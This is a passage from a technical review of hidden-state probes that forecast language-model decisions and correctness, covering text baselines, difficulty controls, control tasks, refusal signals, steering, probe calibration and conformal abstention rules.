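Researchers test whether a probe relies on topic and wording by comparing it with a text baseline, a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. Many baselines use TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives more weight to words that appear in fewer of the texts.

Kazei reports the clearest advantage for hidden states in predicting a decision. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than TF-IDF at telling refusals from wrong answers, and 9.6 points more accurate among questions about events after the model's training data ended, where all the refusals occurred. For predicting correctness, the hidden state added at most 3 points over the best text baseline, and on obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse. Kazei argues that this difference is expected because the model itself produces the refusal, so its late layers must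 encode it, whereas nothing requires the model to represent whether its answer is correct. That argument would also hold if the probe were only reading the first word of the reply. The refusal probe did best at the last layer, where the hidden state determines that word.

*Why2Speak* found that the advantage for the decision was much smaller before the reasoning, and it warns against treating predictable features of the input as a sign that the model has committed to a decision.

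If a probe only ties with a text baseline, the hidden state may still contain a decision, because a good enough reader of the text could match the probe anyway. Beating a text baseline also means little if the baseline is weak. Misleading prompts can make the comparison more demanding. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong capability, and probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-counting classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. However, those probes predicted what the request requires, which is a property of the request and not a choice by the model.

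Another way is to remove the clues from the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and a candidate answer states where it ends up. The researchers arranged the wrong candidates so that a classifier that saw only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. A probe for whether the candidate was right scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on paths too long for the model to track. In the usual setting, where the model writes its own answer, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes.

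Shortcuts can work even on a target chosen to resist them. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice had an accuracy of 0.195 on such a target, compared with 0.020 for the probe.

### Difficulty, length and correctness

The most thorough checks of this kind come from two studies of probes that predict correctness rather than decisions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled 144,000 responses to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models. Their probe uses hidden states from the steps of a finished chain of thought to predict whether the final answer is right. The text baseline uses eleven features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

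| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, ROC-AUC | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text baseline, ROC-AUC | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe after controls, ROC-AUC | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Probe, ECE | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Probe, ECE after temperature scaling | 0.010 | 0.009 |

For the third row, the researchers fitted the probe's scores to five variables: the length of the reasoning, the length of the answer, the problem's difficulty, its source and whether the answer was a number. They subtracted the part of each score that these variables explained and ranked the responses by what was left. The probe's performance dropped, so much of its success is associated with facts that an observer could know without examining the model's hidden states. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the signal was spurious, because the model may itself represent a problem as hard, and the subtraction removes that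 too. The subtraction also removes only linear effects, so some influence of length or difficulty may remain.

The probe beat the text baseline by about 0.035, less than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance before they would credit the hidden states. Its lead would have been larger over a simpler text classifier, because logistic regression on the same eleven features scored only 0.755 and 0.738. The hidden states do seem to contain information that the text features lack, since adding the probe's score to those features raised the baseline's ROC-AUC by about 0.04. The result may also understate how much they contain, because an indexing error took the probe's last reading from an earlier step than intended for about half of the responses.

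The low ECE doesn't show what the probe reads, because a forecaster that used only the difficulty of each problem could also be perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by one fitted number before converting it to a probability, so it can't change the ranking. Good overall calibration can also hide large differences between kinds of failure. When one wrong step had put the solution out of reach, the probe for the 8B model still rated the answer more likely right than wrong in 81% of cases. For wrong answers where the model could still have recovered at every point tested, it did so in 47% of cases. The ECE stayed low partly because only about a sixth of the model's answers were wrong.

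Subhnil and colleagues then trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using as labels estimates of how often the model would succeed if it restarted from various points in a failed attempt. This probe ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order from the first. The probes also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the experiment shows that a probe's output depends on its training as well as on the hidden state.

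*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) uses a cleverer control for difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same layers four times. It answered logic questions by judging from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses that had stated an answer by then. On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct with a ROC-AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens.

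That baseline does not account for difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin expanded the baseline with simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109), so the hidden states' contribution across questions was small and uncertain.

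Kirin next compared pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong, so difficulty can't explain the results. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. But much of the signal was visible in the text, since a fine-tuned text classifier reading the same 48 tokens got 72%. The probe also did well mainly on pairs where the wrong response went on to reach its answer sooner, so it may have been detecting that difference in timing. On school mathematics problems and on a sister model, the same test gave 53% and 57%, neither distinguishable from guessing.

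The same comparison would work for decisions, using two runs of one prompt where one run ends in a tool call and the other doesn't. It wouldn't work at the pre-generation position, because both runs share the same hidden state there. To rule out topic as the explanation at that position, researchers have to change the decision while keeping the request fixed. The experiment that reordered the list of tools did this, and it found good evidence in only one of its three models that the hidden state followed the model's choice.

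### Control tasks

A probe might also succeed because of its own ability to learn the task, and not just because of what the hidden states encode. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this ability by training the same probe on a control task with meaningless labels. If the real task is to label words by part of speech, the control task gives each distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. The probe can only get these tags right by learning which word has which tag.

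*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity means that the probe's success isn't due only to its ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective, which is another reason to start with a linear probe.

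Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. In the control task, the word determines the random label, and a hidden state contains the identity of its word. The paper attributes the contradiction between the tests to the assumption that random labels can't correspond to anything in the hidden states.

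For decisions, the random labels have to follow the suspected shortcut. If the shortcut is topic, all weather requests get one random label and all arithmetic requests another. A probe that predicts these labels on new requests can read the topic, so only accuracy on real decisions above that level suggests it reads anything more. Random labels drawn separately for each request would not work as a control, because no probe could predict them on new requests. A second control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among requests on the same topic, so a probe can learn only each topic's overall rate of tool calls.

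*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predicted whether copying a hidden state into another run would help the model solve a task. States from early in the chain of thought helped more often, so the probes might have relied on position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels within each position. The real probes' ROC-AUC exceeded that of the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't account for the probes' success.

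### Concern without refusal

A hidden state can also represent something that influences the decision without settling it. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave 20 harmful medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless ones to Gemma-3-27B. They read its hidden states with a second model rather than a trained probe. The second model turned each hidden state into a short English description, which a third model labelled as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

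The model refused 14 of the harmful requests and complied with six. While it was reading the requests, concern appeared in descriptions of its hidden states for 11 of the 14 it refused, all six it complied with, and none of the harmless ones. Refusal appeared in the descriptions at this stage for only five of the 14. Once the model was writing its answer, refusal appeared for all 14 and for none of the six.

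Pooling harmful and harmless requests would again overstate how well a forecaster that detected only this concern could predict refusals. Its ROC-AUC would be about 0.78 over all 40 requests but 0.39 among the 20 harmful ones, which is worse than guessing. The probes that Ri and colleagues trained scored 0.84 or above within harmful prompts, so they must detect more than whether a request is harmful, though they could still be detecting how harmful it seems.

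Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse appears to form only during generation. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one layer and only six requests that the model complied with. A description that doesn't mention refusal may also omit information that a trained probe would find, and the describing model may add knowledge of its own. The evidence is stronger that concern and refusal don't always occur together.

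Repeated sampling gives more direct evidence about when refusals form, because it doesn't rely on reading hidden states. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores across all responses to a prompt and across responses that shared one chain of thought.

| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain of thought |
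|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the chain of thought made no difference, because the second column uses five responses at a time and the first uses up to 25. If each response had an independent 4% chance of going against the usual outcome, the smaller sample alone would lower the average from about 0.15 to 0.075. Sample size can't explain GPT-OSS-20B's much larger drop, or the prompts in every model where some chains of thought nearly always led to refusal and others nearly always to compliance.

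The researchers took 32 such prompts for each of two models and sampled ten new completions after each sentence of the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the outcome was mostly settled within the first few sentences and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

On these prompts, the model had not decided by the end of the prompt. It refused in some runs and complied in others from the same hidden state, so a probe could at best predict how likely the model was to refuse. But the researchers chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, and most prompts gave fairly consistent results. Consistent results don't prove that the model decided early, either, since different chains of thought can lead to the same outcome.

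### What steering adds

The steering experiments of Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the directions they used influence the decision. But a direction can do that without encoding the decision itself. If a direction encodes "this question needs live data", for example, pushing the hidden state along it should also produce more tool calls.

In an exploratory experiment on the puzzles, Han and colleagues copied the hidden state from just before the model named one option to just before it named another. The model then named the first option in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the copied state came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. The results suggest that a hidden state can control which option the model mentions next while having little effect on which one it picks.

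If steering along a direction doesn't change a model's answers, that is only weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter. Han and colleagues first tried steering along their probe's direction, and this changed none of 400 answers, even when applied at the point where the model was writing the answer. They drew no conclusion, because a method that can't change the answer there wouldn't reveal an effect anywhere else. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently made the model's answers more accurate, though the tests were small and the directions came from older probes.

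Steering can also work where reading fails. Subhnil and colleagues cite a study in which steering changed the output in five of 72 combinations of model and task where three decoding methods had all failed to read the answer. Success at one therefore doesn't imply success at the other.

Editing the model's hidden states only at the end of the prompt, then letting it reason freely, would test for early decisions better than steering it throughout the reasoning. Researchers would first have to show that this kind of edit can change the choice. If the choice then followed the edit even when the model's reasoning would normally have led elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the decision was in place before the reasoning began.

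### When it doesn't matter what the probe reads

A forecast can be useful whatever it is based on. If a system needs to load weather data before the model requests it, a probe that recognises weather questions is enough. In Kirin, a different probe read each response up to its final-answer line and helped choose which 70% of answers to accept. Of the accepted answers, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% when the choice used surface features alone. In an audit of similar responses, more than half had already stated the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of forecasting one, but either works for deciding whether to trust a finished answer.

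This defence works only if the probe beats simpler sources of the same information. When Kirin let the system wait for four finished answers and check how much they agreed, the probe that read the first 48 tokens added nothing measurable. The probe's advantage is that its prediction is available earlier, but a text classifier may be just as early and doesn't need access to the model's hidden states.

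The requests must also resemble those in the test, because a probe that relies on topic will fail if the link between topic and decision changes, as it can on new data. And the forecast has to separate the cases that matter for the system's purpose. The concern signal in the medical study could be used to send requests to a human reviewer before the model answers, although Hauke and colleagues expect it to flag harmless but sensitive clinical material too. The signal would not help predict which harmful requests the model will answer.

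A probe's usefulness for forecasting doesn't make its forecasts good evidence about the model's reasoning. A developer who sees a probe predict tool calls before the chain of thought begins might conclude that the written reasoning is only for show, and stop monitoring it. If the probe was detecting the prompt's topic rather than a decision, its forecasts wouldn't support that conclusion, however accurate they were.

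## Turning probe scores into probabilities, and abstaining when unsure

A system that acts on a probe's forecast usually does so when the score passes a threshold, such as 0.9. The threshold has a clear meaning only if requests that score 0.9 end in the predicted decision about nine times out of ten. Many probes don't meet this condition, even on requests that closely resemble their training data. Researchers can usually correct the scores with some extra labelled requests. They can also let the probe abstain from forecasting on some requests, and the model then runs as usual.

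### Why a score may not be a probability

Some scores are not on a probability scale. For example, the class-mean method can score a request by the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and a chosen direction. A cosine of 0.3 might correspond to a 20% chance of a tool call in one model and a 95% chance in another, depending on where most of the model's hidden states lie. Converting a cosine into a probability therefore requires labelled requests.

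Logistic regression tends to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that this happens even when the outcomes follow a logistic formula and the training examples far outnumber the input features. When such a classifier gives a probability of 0.9, the true frequency is below 0.9, and the gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of input features per training example. One reason is that the classifier fits some of the random variation in its training labels, which makes its weights too large. The same variation also shifts the direction of the weights away from the best one, which adds noise to every score.

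Suppose half of all requests lead to a tool call and the hidden states contain no information about which half, so the right forecast is always 0.5. By a rough calculation, a logistic regression trained on ten requests for each number in the hidden state would still typically give new requests probabilities of around 0.35 or 0.65. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, that training set would contain about 41,000 labelled requests, far more than most probe studies use.

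When there are fewer training requests than numbers in each hidden state, a classifier can usually separate its training data perfectly. Its weights then grow without limit, and nearly every output is close to 0 or 1. These results are for classifiers without regularisation. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty on large weights generally reduces the overconfidence, but the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found a similar conflict in an image classifier. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, while its log-loss on the test images, which penalises confident mistakes, got worse. A researcher who chooses a probe's penalty by accuracy or ROC-AUC may therefore end up with an overconfident probe.

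Class weighting distorts the probabilities even with unlimited data. When one outcome is much rarer than the other, researchers often multiply the loss on positive cases by a weight *k*, so that the probe doesn't neglect the rare outcome. For a request whose true probability of a call is *p*, the expected loss of an output *s* is then

−[*kp* log *s* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*)],

which is smallest at

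*s* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

Without weighting, *k* is 1 and the best output is *p* itself. With *k* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.8, the best output is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. A probe trained this way would output 0.5 for the umbrella question, although the model calls the tool in eight runs out of ten.

The usual weight is the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones. That gives 0.25 if 80% of requests lead to a call and 19 if only 5% do. A request whose true probability equals the base rate then always gets an output of 0.5.

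| True probability of a call | Output with *k* = 0.25 | Output with *k* = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, trained their probes with this weight. The probes use the hidden state just before an agent's next action to predict whether the agent needs to compress its history or recall something from it. A language model supplied the labels, so the probes predict what the agent needs rather than what it decides to do. Their ROC-AUC was 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data, which avoids the distortion because a threshold depends only on the order of the scores, but the scores would still be misleading as probabilities.

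If the weight is known, a researcher can undo its effect with

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)),

which turns the 0.5 back into 0.8. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) derives corrections of this kind for weighted losses in general. The weight has to be the one that the researcher actually used. Zhang and colleagues, whose probes predict correctness, multiplied the usual ratio by a second number that they tuned, so *k* is the product of the two. The formula also assumes that the probe has reached the optimum for its weighted loss, so it doesn't remove any overconfidence from overfitting. It is often simpler to train without weights and lower the threshold. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, warn against such corrections in logistic regression.

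### Recalibrating on held-out requests

When the cause of the miscalibration is unknown, a researcher can keep the probe fixed and fit a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities. Fitting this function requires validation requests that the probe did not train on. An overfitted probe is nearly always right about its training requests, so using them would make its extreme scores look justified.

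In the table, *z* is the raw score. For a logistic regression, that is the weighted sum before σ maps it to a probability.

| Method | Probability | What the researcher fits | Rough number of validation requests | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(*z*/*T*) | one number, *T* > 0 | one hundred or more | none |
| Platt scaling | σ(*az* + *c*) | a slope *a* and a shift *c* | a few hundred | none if *a* is positive |
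| Isotonic regression | a rising staircase | the place and height of every step | a thousand or more | can create ties, but never reverses the order |

Temperature scaling moves every forecast towards 0.5 if *T* is above 1 and away from 0.5 if *T* is below 1. With *T* = 2, a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The researcher chooses the single *T* that gives the lowest log-loss on the validation requests. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, temperature scaling cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%. On a two-class task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the two methods did about equally well, cutting ECE from 6.6% to 1.8% and 1.7% respectively.

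Temperature scaling can't correct the effect of class weighting, because a forecast of 0.5 corresponds to *z* = 0, and zero divided by any *T* is still zero. In the example with *k* = 0.25, requests with a true probability of 0.8 would stay at 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this, with *a* = 1 and *c* = log 4. It also works on scores that were never probabilities, such as cosines, because it is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that temperature scaling also failed to correct the distortion from class weighting in ensembles of decision trees that predicted which customers would leave a telephone company. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models but slightly harmed one that was already well calibrated.

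Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits the step function that never decreases and has the smallest squared error, merging neighbouring scores whenever their outcomes are in the wrong order. From the lowest score to the highest, the eight requests used earlier to explain the scoring measures had the outcomes direct, direct, call, direct, call, direct, call, call. The method merges the middle four into a step at 0.5, leaves the lowest two at 0 and puts the highest two at 1. The forecasts of 0 and 1 are certain but rest on only two requests each, which is why the method needs so much data. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports that Platt scaling makes better use of a small dataset if the true curve has its assumed shape, and is biased if not, while isotonic regression fits any rising curve but overfits small datasets.

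The data requirements in the table are rules of thumb based on sampling error. With 100 validation requests and a base rate near one half, the shift *c* is typically off by 0.2 or a little more, which moves a forecast of 0.5 by about five percentage points. With 1,000 requests, the error is below two points. Each step of a staircase is an average over only the requests in that step, and an average near 0.5 needs about 280 requests for a typical error of three points. All three methods need more data when the decision is rare.

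### Forecasting only when the probe is confident

Even a well-calibrated probe will often be unsure, and a system doesn't have to act on those forecasts. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built a system that acts only on confident ones. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer classification questions, writing an explanation before each answer. Before the model wrote anything, a linear probe read the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32 and predicted the model's eventual answer. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned the predicted answer and the model wrote nothing. Otherwise, the model explained and answered as usual.

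They tested this on 27 datasets for multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. The multiple-choice questions had only two options and the sentiment labels were positive or not, so a random guess would often be right half the time. For each threshold *q*, Ashok and May looked at the validation questions where the probe's highest probability was at least *q*, and calculated

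agreement(*q*) = questions where the probe predicted the model's answer / questions where it made a prediction.

They used the lowest *q* with an agreement of at least 90%. If no threshold reached 90%, the probe abstained on every question.

The system lowered the cost of running the model by an average of 65%, and by at least 4.7%. Accuracy against the answer key fell by at most 1.34 percentage points on any dataset and rose by 0.46 points on average. On 14 of the 27 datasets, the system cut costs by an average of 63% without losing accuracy.

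A probe can mispredict up to a tenth of the answers with almost no loss of accuracy, because the probe predicts the model's decision, while accuracy measures whether the answer is correct. Suppose the probe makes a prediction on 60 out of 100 two-option questions and mispredicts the model's answer on six. If the model would have answered three of those six correctly, the system gets those three wrong and the other three right, so its accuracy doesn't change. Ashok and May found that the probe tended to mispredict the model on questions that the model got wrong. With four or five options, fewer of the mispredicted answers would happen to be correct.

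They also tested the multiple-choice and sentiment probes on unseen datasets, after training and calibrating them on all the other datasets for the same task. On average, cost fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points. The larger saving may come partly from leaving out the other three tasks, but it may also come from overconfidence. A probe that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions abstains less often, which saves money but causes more errors.

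Ashok and May also trained probes to predict other decisions and properties of the response. In one experiment, the model had to reason aloud and then answer a question or decline it as unanswerable. In another, it had to refuse malicious requests.

| What the probe predicts | Dataset | Share of cases with a forecast | Agreement on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model declines an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
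| Whether the model declines an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Whether the model refuses a request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether the response breaks a required JSON format | Three question-answering sets | over 8% on two sets, none on the third | at least 84% |

JSON is a structured text format that programs can read, and here it had to contain certain fields. Failures to write exactly three bullet points were easier to predict. When the probes had to predict whether the model would be confident in its answer, they typically made a forecast in only about 4% of cases.

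These agreement rates are hard to interpret without base rates. If a model follows the required format 95% of the time, a forecaster that always predicts success will agree with the outcome 95% of the time and never warn of a failure. WildJailbreak mixes harmful and harmless requests, so a probe that only tells the two apart might do well there.

Probes for predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly did little better than chance. Ashok and May suggest that linear probes can't detect a property the model has no information about. That explanation can't hold for correctness in general, since other probes in this literature predict it fairly well, but it may hold for this model and these questions.

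The second negative result comes from CosmoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from every token of the question. Probes on the first quarter of the tokens had accuracy close to chance, and accuracy jumped near the last token. Yet the early probes were as confident as the late ones, or slightly more so. A high probability from a probe is therefore not evidence that the hidden state contains the decision. The 90% rule gives some protection, because a probe with chance accuracy will rarely reach 90% agreement on validation questions at any threshold that accepts more than a handful of them. It will usually abstain on everything.

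### What the threshold guarantees

Ashok and May call their method conformal prediction and write that the probes predict "only when there is a provable guarantee on the estimation error". The proof for conformal prediction applies to a different rule from the one they use.

The standard version, split conformal prediction, gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the steps. Suppose a researcher has 99 validation requests and accepts an error rate of 10%. She scores each request as one minus the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did, so a high score means a bad forecast. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. If it is 0.7, the set for a new request contains every outcome with a probability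 of at least 0.3. The umbrella question, with a forecast of 0.77 for a call, gets the set {call}. A request with a forecast of 0.6 for a call gets {call, direct answer}, which amounts to abstaining.

The set is guaranteed to contain the model's actual decision at least 90% of the time, averaged over all requests. This holds no matter how bad the probe is, but a bad probe will mostly produce sets that contain both outcomes.

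The 90% guarantee applies to all requests together, so the definite forecasts alone can be right less often. Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests get a set with both outcomes, which can't be wrong. The other 400 get a single outcome, and 100 of those are wrong. The sets contain the decision in 900 of the 1,000 cases, but only 75% of the definite forecasts are right. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that once a system selects some of the new requests, those requests no longer resemble the validation set as a whole. It proposes calibrating on the validation requests that remain comparable to the new one after the selection.

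Ashok and May's rule is based on the accuracy of the definite forecasts, which does matter for a system that skips the model's reasoning. But it only guarantees 90% agreement on the validation data. Because they choose the lowest threshold that qualifies, agreement on that data is often barely 90%, partly through luck, and can easily be lower on new data, as with the 84% agreement on one of the JSON datasets.

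Angelopoulos and Bates give a version of the rule with a guarantee. For each threshold, the researcher counts the errors among the accepted validation requests and calculates the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with that count. She starts with strict thresholds and loosens them as long as this upper bound stays within her maximum acceptable error rate. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the error rate of the accepted forecasts on new requests will then also be within that limit.

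The stricter rule matters most when the probe accepts few requests. If it accepts 20 validation requests and gets two wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 28%. With 20 errors in 200 accepted requests, the bound is about 14%. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the probe can make no more than 12 errors in 200 accepted requests. Even with no errors, certification requires at least 29 accepted requests, so a probe that accepts only 4% of requests needs a validation set of more than 700.

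All of these rules depend on new requests being like the validation requests. Split conformal prediction specifically requires exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines this to mean that reordering the validation requests and the new one would not change their joint distribution. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. If the validation requests are about the weather and the new one is about deleting files, that chance may not be 90%. The threshold rules have the same weakness, because the error rate on weather requests is poor evidence of the error rate on file-deletion requests. Angelopoulos and Bates assume that all requests are independent draws from one distribution. Ashok and May deliberately break that condition by testing on unseen datasets,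 so their good results there are empirical and not guaranteed by a theorem.

### Forecasts of the world and forecasts of the model

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 paper, studies language models that predict news events. A typical question asks which court will hold a rapper's first hearing. The paper uses "forecast" to mean predicting either whether the model's answer will turn out to be right or which answer the model will give. The first is a correctness target, checked against real events, and the second is a decision.

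Most of the paper's calibration results concern whether answers are correct. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for this task, states a probability with each answer. Its stated confidence averaged about 50%, but only 37% of its answers were right. The researchers trained a probe on hidden states from the prompt and most of the reasoning, then compared the probe's predictions with the stated probabilities on 302 questions, with ten runs per question.

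| | Probe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| ECE | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| ECE, sports questions from another source | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| ECE, Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, so the probe's advantage on the main test set was entirely in calibration. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right 44% of the time.

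Attention probes, the kind Boppana and colleagues used, ranked answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes, which summarise how features of the hidden states vary together across the text, ranked answers equally well and were much better calibrated. The researchers did not recalibrate the probes. They trained each one with log-loss and kept the version with the lowest loss on validation questions, which helps prevent overconfidence from training too long.

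The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the researchers did not recalibrate the stated probabilities. Since the ranking was the same, isotonic regression on the stated probabilities would probably have closed much of the gap. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the researchers did recalibrate the alternatives. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe's ECE was still much lower than the best alternative's, 0.083 against 0.270. For a version trained to state its confidence accurately, recalibrated stated confidence did slightly better than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found, on four sets of factual questions, that a correctness probe reading the hidden state after the chain of thought was better calibrated than stated confidence.

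The researchers predicted the model's own answer without a probe, by giving the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty chain of thought and making it answer at once. This forced answer matched the most common answer from ten runs with reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Answers could be any short phrase, so matches by chance would be rare. The model's stated probabilities were also similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set.

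The paper concludes that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". But on a third of the main test questions, the forced answer differed from the answer given after reasoning. Some of those differences may be random, since even at the lowest sampling temperature, a single run of the 8B model with reasoning gave the question's most common answer only 66% of the time. The 67% match rate could therefore be close to the highest possible for a single sampled answer, or well below it, depending on how consistent the 32B model is.

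The two predictions differ when the model is wrong. If the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%. A perfect forecaster of the model's decisions would predict those wrong answers too, while a well-calibrated correctness probe should give them a low probability of being right. Saving tokens requires a forecast of the model's decision, but a user deciding whether to believe an answer needs an estimate of its correctness.

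### When one number recovers most of the gap

A badly placed threshold can also make a language model's answers look uninformed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, published in September 2026, gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 cases, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe predicted with 89.8% accuracy whether the conclusion followed. The probe's target was the correct answer, not the model's choice, which would be trivial to predict here.

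The model's output scores also help distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, so a probe may not be the only way to reach this knowledge. The margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO", was usually larger for valid conclusions. But it was positive for every conclusion, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model always said "YES". To correct for this, the researchers subtracted one fitted number from all the margins and used the sign of the result as the answer. They fitted the number on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure.

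| | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Margin with one fitted offset | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Probe | 0.964 | 89.8% |

The single offset closed 31 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% and moved the average margin almost exactly to zero. The probe's higher ROC-AUC shows that the hidden states contained some information missing from the margin, but this advantage in ROC-AUC shrank to 0.008 in the 8B model of the same family.

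The offset is equivalent to Platt scaling with a shift *c* and the slope fixed at 1. Temperature scaling would not have changed any of the predictions, because dividing a margin by a positive temperature does not change its sign. Anyone who claims that a probe finds hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with the model's own output scores after correcting those scores with an offset.

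The offset correction worked on new logical structures but only partly on new wordings of the question. Accuracy was 77% to 83% where the two wordings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. In another test, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO". With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had a ROC-AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No offset can correct a reversed ranking, but Platt scaling could by fitting a negative slope, though only if the researcher had labelled examples in that format.

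## A worked case: choosing whether a model should think before answering

Some models can either write a long chain of thought before answering or answer almost immediately. If a system could predict which questions the model will get right without the long reasoning, it could skip the reasoning on those. Tan, He and colleagues tested seven methods for making this choice in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025). They report ROC-AUC, ECE and Brier score for the same task on four datasets, so readers can check whether the measures agree.

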